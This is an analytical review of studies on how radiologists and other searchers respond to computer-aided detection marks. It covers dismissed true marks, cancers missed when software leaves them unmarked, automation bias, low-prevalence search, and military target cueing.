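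Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reports that Elodia Cole and colleagues at the Medical University of South Carolina found radiologists responded even less to the marks on digital mammograms. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with Second Look, and another 15 read a different 300 with a later version of ImageChecker. Half the cases in each set were cancers. Average sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% with Second Look and from 51% to 53% with ImageChecker, while specificity fell by one or two points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The radiologists left their ratings unchanged 97.6% of the time with Second Look and 98% of the time with ImageChecker.

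Second Look alone marked 75% of the 150 cancers, so it must have marked at least 26% of them, or about 39, that the average radiologist had not recalled. On average, the marks led to a net gain of about three recalled cancers, though four radiologists in each group improved significantly. Earlier researchers had suggested that CAD helps radiologists with less experience of mammography, but Cole's team found no such link.

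### Why dismissing a mark is usually right

Nishikawa's explanation, in an interview for Yeager (2012), in *In CAD We Trust?*, is that radiologists rarely see the marks do any good. Of every 1,000 women screened, about four have cancer, and the radiologist may miss one of the four. The software places an average of half a false mark on each image, or two on a standard set of four, which makes 2,000 false marks. Suppose it also marks all four cancers, and count each cancer as one mark. Then:

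chance that a given mark is on a cancer = 4 ÷ (4 + 2,000) ≈ 0.2%

The radiologist has already noticed three of the four, so those marks add nothing. For a mark on an area that the radiologist had passed over:

chance that it is on a cancer = 1 ÷ (1 + 2,000) ≈ 0.05%

A radiologist who dismissed every such mark without looking would be right 2,000 times out of 2,001 and get no benefit from CAD. Lehman and colleagues' estimate of false marks per extra cancer implies odds no better than this.

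Radiologists are supposed to look again at each marked area, and a suspicious appearance raises the odds of cancer. About one in 25 American recalls finds a cancer. If a radiologist recalls a woman once her chance of cancer reaches that level, 4%, then raising it from one in 2,000 would take a feature about 80 times as common in overlooked cancers as in false marks. Few overlooked cancers are likely to look that distinctive, because the radiologist would already have noticed them.

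The same feature should indicate cancer much more often in an enriched test set. In Nishikawa's experiment, there were about 14 useful marks for every 600 false ones. An area with that feature would have about a two-in-three chance of being cancer in the experiment, compared with 4% in the clinic. Radiologists who kept to their clinical habits would have dismissed many marks they should have accepted. This could also explain the small response in Cole's study, where half the cases were cancers. This explanation gives no reason to expect radiologists to accept more marks in ordinary screening, where a marked area is far less likely to be cancer.

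Experience tends to strengthen the habit of dismissing marks, because radiologists are right to dismiss the false ones and may not learn that they dismissed a true one for a year or more, if ever. Nishikawa suggested that clinics review the cancers they have missed and check which ones the software had marked, so that radiologists would see what they could have caught by acting on the marks. He also favoured displays that colour each mark by its probability of cancer, or that show a mark only when the radiologist clicks on a doubtful area.

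But neither Nishikawa nor Cole varied the number of false marks to see whether radiologists dismissed more of the true ones, so these experiments don't show that false alarms caused the dismissals, although that is plausible. A radiologist may also look carefully at a correctly marked place and see nothing wrong. The dismissals of subtle cancers in CADET II fit this explanation. Nishikawa also found that radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the software had marked the cancer in only one of the two views in which it was visible. This fits too, because cancers marked in both views tend to be more obvious.

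Results for chest X-rays are similar. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, 25 of which were on nodules of low or very low visibility. If poor visibility is the main cause of these dismissals, reducing false marks would help less than Nishikawa's explanation suggests.

### Responding to marks while dismissing most of them

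Other evidence shows that readers do respond to marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancers had appeared after a negative screen. With CAD, their recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for women with cancer and from 16.9% to 23.9% for women without cancer. All 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used CAD. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, Alberdi and colleagues also found that a mark made readers more likely to note an area and to consider it suspicious.

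In their study of films from 1996, Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled 97 of the 119 cancers that the software had marked correctly, or 82%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Nishikawa's finding that radiologists ignored 71% of correct marks, because its denominator includes cancers that readers had noticed before they saw any marks. The original readers had detected 80 of the 119 cancers in 1996 without CAD.

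The same reader can recall 82% of correctly marked cancers, as in Gilbert and colleagues' study, and ignore 71% of the marks that could have made a difference, as in Nishikawa's. Suppose the software correctly marks 100 cancers and the reader has already noticed 75 of them, a figure assumed for this example. If the reader then acts on 29% of the marks on the other 25, that adds about seven, for a total of 82.

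Readers can also benefit from marks while dismissing nearly all of them. In a study of 12,860 women in Texas, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey rejected 97.4% of the marks, according to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. The number of cancers found still rose from 41 to 49, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Nearly all the marks are false, so a high rate of dismissal is not in itself a sign of failure. Readers should be judged by how many of the few useful marks they accept.

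Readers seem to distinguish somewhat between marks. The version of ImageChecker that Gilbert and colleagues used drew larger marks where the program calculated a higher probability of cancer. Among cancers that it marked as masses, readers recalled 94% of those with large marks and 71% of those with small ones. Among healthy women with mass marks, they recalled 10% of those with large marks and 5% of those with small ones. The readers may have used mark size as a guide, or the larger marks may have fallen on tissue that already looked more suspicious.

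### Scepticism towards more accurate software

Reducing false alarms may not be enough to make readers trust AI screening software more. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, radiologists discussed every examination that either of two readers or the AI had flagged, and decided together whom to recall. They recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Among the women they recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

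Multiplying the two rates gives about five cancers found per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, and about ten per 1,000 flagged by the AI alone. The radiologists seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI. Another possible reason, according to Karin Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the trial, is that the AI may have picked up signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. Only follow-up of the women who were not recalled can show how many cancers the radiologists passed over.

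Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that scepticism towards the machine also has benefits. Four radiologists, acting as second readers, reviewed first opinions from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and most of these corrections removed false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI.

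## London experiments on cancers the software left unmarked

A reader who dismisses a correct mark does as well as they would have without the software. A missing mark can do more harm, because it may lead a reader to pass over a cancer they would have caught alone. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues at City University London ran experiments in which the software failed often enough to measure this effect. They started from a British trial in which CAD had made no difference on average.

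### A trial with no average effect

Paul Taylor of University College London and colleagues wanted to know whether CAD could make less qualified readers good enough to replace a radiologist as second reader. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005), Taylor, Champness and colleagues report a study of 50 readers at five English screening centres: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read the same 180 cases twice, once with ImageChecker and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The cases included 60 cancers, of which screening had detected 40. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists had found, in hindsight, on the earlier films.

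Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reported in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* that readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without CAD and 24.2% with it. Specificity hardly changed either, and radiologists and radiographers did about equally well.

Taylor's team then tried a set of 120 films designed to favour CAD. The set included 44 cancers, all previously missed by a reader, and the team gave preference to cancers that the software marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81% (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.3 to 6.4 percentage points).

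One natural conclusion was that the readers had ignored the marks. Alberdi's group, which studies the reliability of systems that combine people and machines, wanted to know how often readers miss cancers that the software fails to mark correctly. The trial provided little evidence on this because only about 16 of its 60 cancers lacked a correct mark, so the group put together a set with more such cancers.

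### Sixty cases with twenty software failures

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked another 11 only in places away from the cancer, and put no marks on the films of the other nine. The researchers otherwise kept the set as close as they could to those in the trial, and they did not tell readers that the software now failed more often. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases once, with CAD.

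These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but the figure was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same films without CAD. This group recalled 68%.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks on the film (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
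| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |

The gap between readers with and without CAD was widest for cancers on films with no marks. It was statistically significant for these cancers and for cancers on films where the software had marked only other areas. It was also significant for healthy cases with no marks, but there the readers with CAD did better. The differences on correctly marked cancers and on healthy cases with marks could be due to chance.

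Six senior readers from the group without CAD looked again at all 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was, and their answers suggested that six of the cancers did not show on the mammogram. The software had put no marks on four of these six films. The six also included two cancers that none of the readers with CAD had recalled. Six readers without CAD had recalled one of those two and four had recalled the other, perhaps because of something else on the film.

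With the six doubtful cancers excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. On films with no marks, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. On films where CAD had marked only areas away from the cancer, the figures were 55% and 67%. All three differences remained significant. But only five of the remaining cancers were on films with no marks, and a test across 39 readers cannot show that the result would hold for other cancers of this kind.

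### Whether the two groups were comparable

The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they decided on a comparison group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. This difference probably matters little, because radiologists and radiographers had performed similarly in the trial.

A more worrying problem is that the readers with CAD also did worse on correctly marked cancers, which missing marks can't explain. If they were nine percentage points worse at recalling any cancer, only 16 of the 25 points on films with no marks would be left for the missing marks to explain. With the six doubtful cancers removed, 12 of 21 points would be left. On films where the software marked only other places, only three or four points would be left.

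Even this subtraction may overstate the effect of missing marks. Most readers recall an obvious cancer, so a stricter reader loses few percentage points on obvious cancers and more on doubtful ones. Odds give a fairer comparison. If one group merely needs more suspicion before recalling anybody, its odds of recall should fall by roughly the same factor for every kind of case. The published percentages, without the six doubtful cancers, give these odds ratios:

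| | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks | 33% | 54% | 0.42 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Healthy, no marks | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |
| Healthy, with marks | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |

In every row, the readers with CAD had roughly half the odds of recalling a woman that the readers without it had. The ratios come from rounded percentages and few cases, so the differences between them mean little. A similar ratio in every row is about what one would expect if the 20 readers with CAD were less willing to recall women than the other 19, whatever the marks showed. Taken alone, the experiment is weaker evidence about missing marks than the contrast between 21% and 46% suggests.

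The software may have made the readers stricter about which cases they recalled. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who know they will see the software's marks later may be less inclined to recall a doubtful case at the first look. They could do this without dropping a suspicion because a mark was missing, so they would still be following the manufacturer's instructions.

But CAD doesn't always push readers in that direction. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the odds that the 19 radiologists would recall a woman rose by a factor of about 1.5 with CAD, whether or not she had cancer, even though the software had failed to mark 15 of the 31 cancers. The radiologists seem to have lowered their threshold for recall in general, which more than made up for any harm from the missing marks.

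The hidden failure rate also affects how to interpret the London result. In each of the trial's three sets, the software had left one or two cancers and six to eleven healthy cases unmarked, so perhaps one unmarked film in six showed a cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked films, or one in three, did. Readers who relied on their experience from the trial would have trusted an unmarked film too much.

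Some of the readers did not notice the change. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. The experiment therefore measured how readers perform when software gets worse without their knowledge. Software can also get worse unnoticed outside a laboratory, but the harm at the usual failure rate would probably be smaller.

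### The same readers with and without marks

Comparing readers with themselves avoids the problem of differences between groups. Alberdi and colleagues went back to the trial, in which every reader had seen every case with and without computer aid, and picked out the cancers that a reader had judged correctly in one session and wrongly in the other.

| Changed decisions on cancers | Better with CAD | Worse with CAD |
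|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 147 | 113 |
| Not correctly marked | 73 | 89 |

Readers often change their minds about a difficult film, with or without software. But if the marks had no influence, the balance between changes for the better and changes for the worse should be the same in both rows. The difference between the rows was statistically significant (P = 0.027), but this P value somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test assumes independent decisions and the same 50 readers and 60 cancers appear repeatedly.

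The clearest effect in the trial was that readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy cases when they could see that the software had left them unmarked. They recalled 15.5% of these cases without CAD and 9.7% with it. For healthy cases that the software had marked, the rate barely changed, from 18.9% to 20.0%. Readers seem to have taken an unmarked film as a sign that the woman was healthy, and they were usually right.

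Stephen Taplin's team in Seattle measured the corresponding harm by having 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart, according to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. Of the women, 114 developed cancer within a year, 113 developed it during the following year, and 114 stayed cancer-free for two years. For the cancers that appeared within a year, overall sensitivity was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it.

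The radiologists identified 82.7% of the cancers the software marked without CAD and 83.1% with it, a negligible gain, but their sensitivity for unmarked cancers fell from 37.4% to 30.1% with CAD. Taplin's team found that this difference in CAD's effect between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant. Nearly all of it came from the loss on unmarked cancers.

This is better evidence than the London comparison of two groups. The same radiologists took part in both conditions, and their odds of recognising a cancer fell by more than a quarter when it was unmarked but not when it was marked. A general change in strictness would have affected both marked and unmarked cancers. Lehman and colleagues cite the result when discussing the lower sensitivity with CAD among their 107 radiologists.

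In another experiment, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise, Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the marks. Seven radiologists read mammograms under five conditions, one without marks and four with different rates of missed cancers and false marks. When the marks were less accurate in both respects, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. The false marks may have contributed by drawing the radiologists' attention away from the rest of the film.

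### Shortened search and misplaced reassurance

There are two likely ways a missing mark leads to a missed cancer. A reader who counts on the software to point out anything important may stop searching early and never see the cancer. Or the reader may see it, be unsure whether it is suspicious, and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless.

Direct observation supports the idea that the absence of a mark reassures readers. Over about a month, members of Alberdi's team watched readers use CAD, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked some of them to think aloud. Some readers gave the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman. Another reader, looking at a case with dense breasts, said the mark would probably tip the decision towards recall, though the area did not look like a mass. Readers also formed ideas about what the software would and wouldn't mark, and used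 them to interpret its marks.

Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence in the trial or the later experiments that readers paid less attention to unmarked films. But they analysed only readers' final decisions, which are the same whether a reader overlooks a cancer or sees it and dismisses it.

The trial's readers had recorded more detail in their paper reports, where they drew the areas they noticed on a diagram and rated each from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, transferred these drawings to a database, using transparencies to match them to the cancers and the software's marks. They concentrated on 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. These contained 82 cancerous areas, of which the software had marked 48 correctly.

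| Change with CAD, in percentage points | Reader noted the area | Reader rated it 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous area, correctly marked | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancerous area, not correctly marked | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| Harmless area with a false mark | +12.3 | +4.9 |

All six changes were statistically significant. Correct marks helped readers a little, about half as much as missing marks harmed them. CAD had no significant effect across all the cancerous areas combined or on the recall of whole cases.

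Drawings of unmarked cancerous areas with a rating below 3 became less common, by one percentage point. This fits slightly better with readers having shortened their search than with a missing mark having only reassured them about things they had already seen. Reassured readers might have gone on drawing these areas but given them lower ratings, which would have made such drawings more common. The result doesn't settle how readers came to miss the areas, because a reader who had decided that an area was harmless may not have drawn it.

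In about 13.5% of the database's recalls for these 45 cancer cases, the reader had picked out an area other than the cancer. The usual measure of success counts such a recall as correct, although the further tests may then concentrate on the wrong part of the breast. There were 196 of these recalls with CAD and 196 without it, so they don't explain the effects of the marks. The 13.5% figure depends on one expert's judgement of where the cancers were and on how strictly one defines a match.

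Recording eye movements would show more directly whether readers search less, which would help in choosing a remedy. Few researchers have measured how marks change the search, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. If readers stop searching too early, they should finish before they see any marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets when they worked in that order. This order protects less against misplaced reassurance, because a reader who has finished searching can still use the marks to settle a doubt.

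Telling readers to give no weight to a missing mark may not work either. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that people can follow this instruction, since they may not know when they are breaking it, and question whether they should. In the trial, the software left at most 10% of the cancers blank, compared with roughly a fifth of the healthy cases, so a blank film at least halved the odds of cancer, and ignoring it would discard useful information.

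Some users saw nothing wrong with treating marks as evidence. When Alberdi told a 2008 conference that marks should draw attention to an area without suggesting that it was cancer, a radiologist in the audience disagreed. "That is exactly what CAD is for," the radiologist said, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

An unmarked film is reassuring on average, but the software tends to miss the subtle cancers that readers are also unsure about. A missing mark is therefore least informative in the doubtful cases where readers most want help. Alberdi's group suggest occasionally including cases with known software errors in the normal workload, to remind readers what the software can miss.

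### Gains and losses behind a zero average

The effect of CAD on sensitivity is a weighted sum of its effects on marked and unmarked cancers:

change in sensitivity = (share of cancers marked × gain on marked cancers) − (share unmarked × loss on unmarked cancers)

In the trial, the software correctly marked about three-quarters of the cancers. With CAD, readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of these and 2.3 points fewer of the rest. Neither change was significant by itself, and together they give:

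(0.75 × 1.6) − (0.25 × 2.3) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

This matches the trial's tiny overall improvement. The same effects would have produced a net loss if the software had marked fewer than about 59% of the cancers. In Taplin's experiment, the gain was 0.4 points and the loss was 7.3, so the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for the gain to offset the loss. These thresholds assume that readers would respond to the marks in the same way whatever the software's accuracy, which is unlikely. But they show how much an average can depend on the cases the researchers choose.

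For this reason, Gadala (2017), in *Automation bias*, prefers a broader definition of automation bias than usual: any error a person makes with a tool but would not have made without it, even if the person's overall performance improves. By that definition, a trial can contain a lot of automation bias and still show no average effect.

The benefits and harms may also fall on different readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such differences in the trial. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. It was zero for 18 of the 60 cancers, which all 50 readers had recalled. They measured each reader's ability to discriminate between cancers and healthy cases as:

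discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 on this measure, and a perfect reader scores 1. Without CAD, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The researchers then fitted two statistical models that predicted how likely a reader was to recall a cancer, one with CAD and one without, from the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability. Subtracting one prediction from the other showed where CAD seemed to help and where it seemed to hurt. They used these results to choose cutoffs that separated the six most discriminating readers from the other 44, and the 15 hard cancers from the 45 easy ones.

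Finally, they compared the actual decisions within these groups. With CAD, the 44 readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers than without it (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), which amounts to about 32 more correct decisions. The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the hard cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions. Because the first group was so much larger, its small improvement could offset the large decline in the second.

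The second result would be troubling if it held generally, because screening programmes rely most on their best readers for hard cases. But the method was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the differences lay, so the confidence intervals are narrower than they should be. The loss among the six readers also amounts to about 13 decisions out of 90.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Readers selected for an unusually good performance tend to do less well the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. That argument isn't strong, because the correlation was close to significant (P = 0.08).

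Luck could explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it. Without CAD, the six readers recalled 40.4% of the hard cancers and the other 44 recalled 29.3%. If the six had led only by luck, their rate would have fallen to about 29% on a second reading. With CAD, it fell to about 26%. Luck could therefore account for at most roughly 11 of the 14.5 points lost.

In their analysis of the readers' drawings, Alberdi and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring ability over both sessions, with and without CAD. They still found that the most effective 10% to 20% of readers did worse with the software on cancerous areas of moderate difficulty. The software had marked these areas correctly, so missing marks can't be the reason. The researchers suggest that strong readers find the marks distracting, or that they have seen so many false marks that a mark makes them less suspicious of a borderline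 area. The less effective readers, who made up most of the sample, benefited from correct marks.

The 2013 reanalysis does not link the loss to missing marks either. A link is plausible because the software failed to mark 11 of the 15 hard cancers, but when the researchers analysed marked and unmarked cancers separately, the effect on the six best readers was not significant in either group. The evidence that missing marks cause missed cancers comes mainly from Taplin's experiment and the readers' drawings.

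### Cancers that both reader and software miss

Even if readers used every mark perfectly, CAD could help only with cancers that it marked and they would otherwise miss. The trial had fewer of these than expected from the average error rates. Without CAD, readers missed 14% of the cancers the software marked correctly and 57% of those it did not. The software marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 hard ones.

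Readers missed about a quarter of the cancers, and the software failed to mark about a quarter. If these failures had been unrelated, they would have occurred together in about 6% of readings (0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06), but they did so in 14%. CAD could therefore have raised sensitivity by only 10.5 percentage points, compared with about 18 if the failures had been unrelated. Readers using it gained about half a point.

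This overlap limits the benefit of CAD and makes its failures more harmful. A reader who is certain of a cancer will recall the woman with or without a mark, but an unsure reader may rely on the software, which usually left hard cancers unmarked. If its failures had been spread evenly over easy and hard cancers, most of the missing marks would have been on cancers that readers recognised anyway.

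Alberdi's group conclude that designers should aim for software that fails on different cases than its users do, even if its average accuracy stays the same. A program that marked fewer obvious cancers and more subtle ones would add more to what readers can do alone. It could also place fewer false marks, because it would not have to be sensitive to every kind of abnormality.

Raising the software's average detection rate could even lead readers to miss more of the hard cancers. If a new version marks more of the easy cancers but no more of the hard ones, readers gain little, because they already find the easy ones. They may also trust an unmarked film more, although a hard cancer is as likely as before to go unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis that still needs its own experiment.

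## Marked targets in laboratory and military search tasks

The loss on unmarked cancers might come from something peculiar to mammography, such as the look of breast tissue or years of work with one product. Psychologists have looked for the same loss in simpler searches, where they plant the targets themselves. They know that each target is visible, and they can randomly assign people to search with or without marks. The London researchers had neither advantage when they compared their two groups of readers.

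### How much of the image people search

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe recorded eye movements for *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). Their 47 untrained observers looked for targets in grainy visual noise. In some searches, simulated software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the look-alikes.

In the first experiment, marks on possible targets made observers better overall at telling targets from look-alikes. But observers missed unmarked targets more often than comparable targets in searches without marks, and they looked at less of the image. This is direct evidence that marks can shorten a search, which is one of the two explanations for missed cancers.

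In the second experiment, the marks helped observers identify an item rather than find it. Observers again searched less of the image, but this time they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, so searching less doesn't always lead to more misses. The marks brought no overall benefit.

How much a misplaced mark harms a search may depend on how far people trust the marks. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) compared red circles that usually highlighted the target with circles that were often wrong. When the usually reliable circle appeared in the wrong place, participants gave up sooner and missed more targets. The unreliable circles had no such effect. This fits the suspicion of Alberdi's group that better software could make people worse at catching what it still misses, although it would also miss less.

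### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In their artificial search task, participants missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, report that the effect has persisted despite many attempts to remove it. They cite the explanation that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and also become less willing to say that a target is present.

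A correct mark counteracts the first problem by drawing attention to a target the person might never have looked at. A missing or misplaced mark does not help, and may make the problem worse if the person was already inclined to stop searching.

Melina Kunar and colleagues at the University of Warwick study this combination with people with no medical training. They teach participants to recognise a few cancers, paste these cancers onto normal mammograms, and draw red boxes to imitate software marks. In a 2017 experiment that Kunar and Watson summarise, participants missed very few of the cancers inside a box. When the box was absent or in the wrong place, they missed more cancers than people who had never seen boxes.

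In their own later experiments, Kunar and Watson put a box on 60% of the cancers, drew it in the wrong place for another 20%, and left the remaining 20% without one. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Half the images contained a cancer in one experiment and only a tenth did in another. From these numbers one can work out how much a box, or its absence, told the participants:

| Chance of cancer | Cancer in half the images | Cancer in a tenth |
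|---|---|---|
| Inside a given box | 57% | 20% |
| Elsewhere, if the box is wrong | 44% | 8% |
| In an image with no box | 21% | 3% |

The software's error rates are the same in both columns, but a participant who had looked inside a box and found nothing had good reason to keep searching in the first experiment and much less reason in the second, where targets were rarer. When targets are rare, people are more inclined to stop searching early, and stopping early is more often right. Cancer is much rarer in real screening, so a blank film is even more reassuring there.

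### Warnings and stated accuracy

Kunar and Watson tested whether a warning would keep people searching. In each of three experiments, half of the 40 participants heard about the benefits of the boxes and half about the drawbacks. The first warning, that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly, was mild and made no measurable difference.

In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the boxes and the other to ignore them because they were often incorrect. When the box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers (P = 0.04). It also raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it did no worse when the box was in the right place. But the evidence on missed cancers is thin. Kunar and Watson calculated that the data were only about twice as likely if the instructions had an effect as if they had none.

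In the more realistic condition, where only a tenth of the images contained cancer, the same warning no longer helped people find cancers that the marks had left out. It still reduced false alarms by helping them reject wrong marks, and the evidence for this effect was stronger.

No group in these experiments received neutral instructions, so the differences could mean that the warning helped, that the praise did harm, or both. Participants told to ignore the boxes kept responding to them, which supports Alberdi's doubt that people can follow such an instruction.

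The first experiment also provides evidence for the second explanation of missed cancers, misplaced reassurance. Its images contained benign lumps as well as cancers, and participants had to say which they had found. They were more likely to call a cancer benign if the software had drawn a box somewhere else. In these cases they had seen the cancer, so a shortened search can't explain the mistake. Kunar and Watson caution that this result has appeared in only some of their laboratory's experiments.

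Another possible remedy is to tell people how accurate the software is. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) reports an online test of this with 645 people. Each person saw 200 images, 12 of which showed a cancer. Boxes highlighted 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and half of these groups were told the figure in advance. Another group searched without boxes.

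Knowing the accuracy figure had no effect on misses. It increased false alarms when the figure was 33% or 67%, but not when it was 83%. The study's title calls this an impairment, which is true only compared with people who had boxes but no figure. Compared with the group without boxes, the informed groups did not raise significantly more false alarms, and the uninformed group with the least accurate boxes raised significantly fewer. Disclosing the figure therefore seems to have removed an advantage rather than made anyone perform worse than people without boxes.

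The wording of the figure may have misled people. Participants learned that the box would highlight the cancer 83% of the time, which is the software's sensitivity. It is easy to hear this as the chance that a given box is right. But in that condition ten boxes were on cancers, one was in the wrong place on an image with cancer, and 47 were on healthy images:

chance that a given box is right = 10 ÷ (10 + 1 + 47) ≈ 17%

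People who confused the two numbers would accept too many boxes. But this confusion can't be the whole explanation, because it should have caused the most errors at 83%, where disclosure made no difference.

The result on misses is also weak evidence about unmarked cancers. Kunar and colleagues counted all missed cancers together, and participants with the most accurate boxes saw only two cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Better detection of marked cancers could have hidden worse detection of the others, as it did in the British trial.

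### Scouts looking for tanks

Military researchers had asked a similar question years earlier because they wanted to give soldiers and pilots displays that mark targets. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a study for the US Army, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people play scouts in a simulated landscape. Eight had Army ties through the reserve officers' training corps or the National Guard, and the other eight were University of Illinois students or staff.

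Each participant sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. On 90% of the trials the terrain held one camouflaged tank, one soldier or one land mine. The display cued every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. The cue was an arrow that always pointed towards a real target and changed into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view.

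On the remaining 10% of trials, a nuclear device appeared near a tank or a soldier. The display never cued the device, but the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and they had made it contrast more with the background than the other targets did.

The cues made the search much faster. Mines appeared both with and without a cue, which allows a fair comparison, and cueing did not significantly change how many of them participants found. Participants found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. But they reported only 72% of the nuclear devices beside an uncued soldier and 53% of those beside a cued tank.

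The gap of 19 percentage points (P = 0.002) was statistically significant and suggests that the cue drew attention away from a more important object nearby, but two features of the design weaken this conclusion. A trial ended as soon as the participant reported something, so someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no chance to notice the device afterwards. The loss might be smaller in work where the search continues after the first find. The comparison also confounds the cue with the object, because every tank had a cue and no soldier did. A tank might attract more attention than a soldier even without an arrow. The researchers could have settled this by placing devices beside cued and uncued mines, but they never did.

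Participants also missed 28% of the devices when no cue distracted them, although the devices were the easiest targets to see. Not expecting an object seems to have reduced detection at least as much as the cue did, much as Wolfe's low-prevalence effect would predict.

Participants with Army ties gained as much from the cues as civilians did when looking for mines, but with only eight people in each group, only a large difference would have been visible.

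Yeh (2000) then varied the reliability of the cues in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, and found that people noticed unexpected targets beside a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. The result for red circles, from a different laboratory and task 25 years later, agrees with this. Both indicate that people search more widely around a machine's cues after they have seen it fail.

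Researchers have since repeated such experiments with modern headsets. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people to find one object among 48 in a room, either unaided or with cues that were occasionally wrong. The cues made people faster and more accurate but were sometimes too persuasive.

### Radar images and a real detection program

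The cues in Yeh's first experiment came from the experimenters. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman used a real detection program and real radar images, which the US Air Force had collected on flights over Florida. Each image showed a Scud missile launcher, a truck of similar size and a communications van. The program picked out the four most suspicious spots in each image, and the researchers drew a box around each.

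Twelve volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base had to point to the launcher in 180 images with boxes and in the same 180 images without them. They could switch the boxes off or point to a place outside them. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

| | Correct | Average time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| All four boxes false | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
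| Boxes on launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

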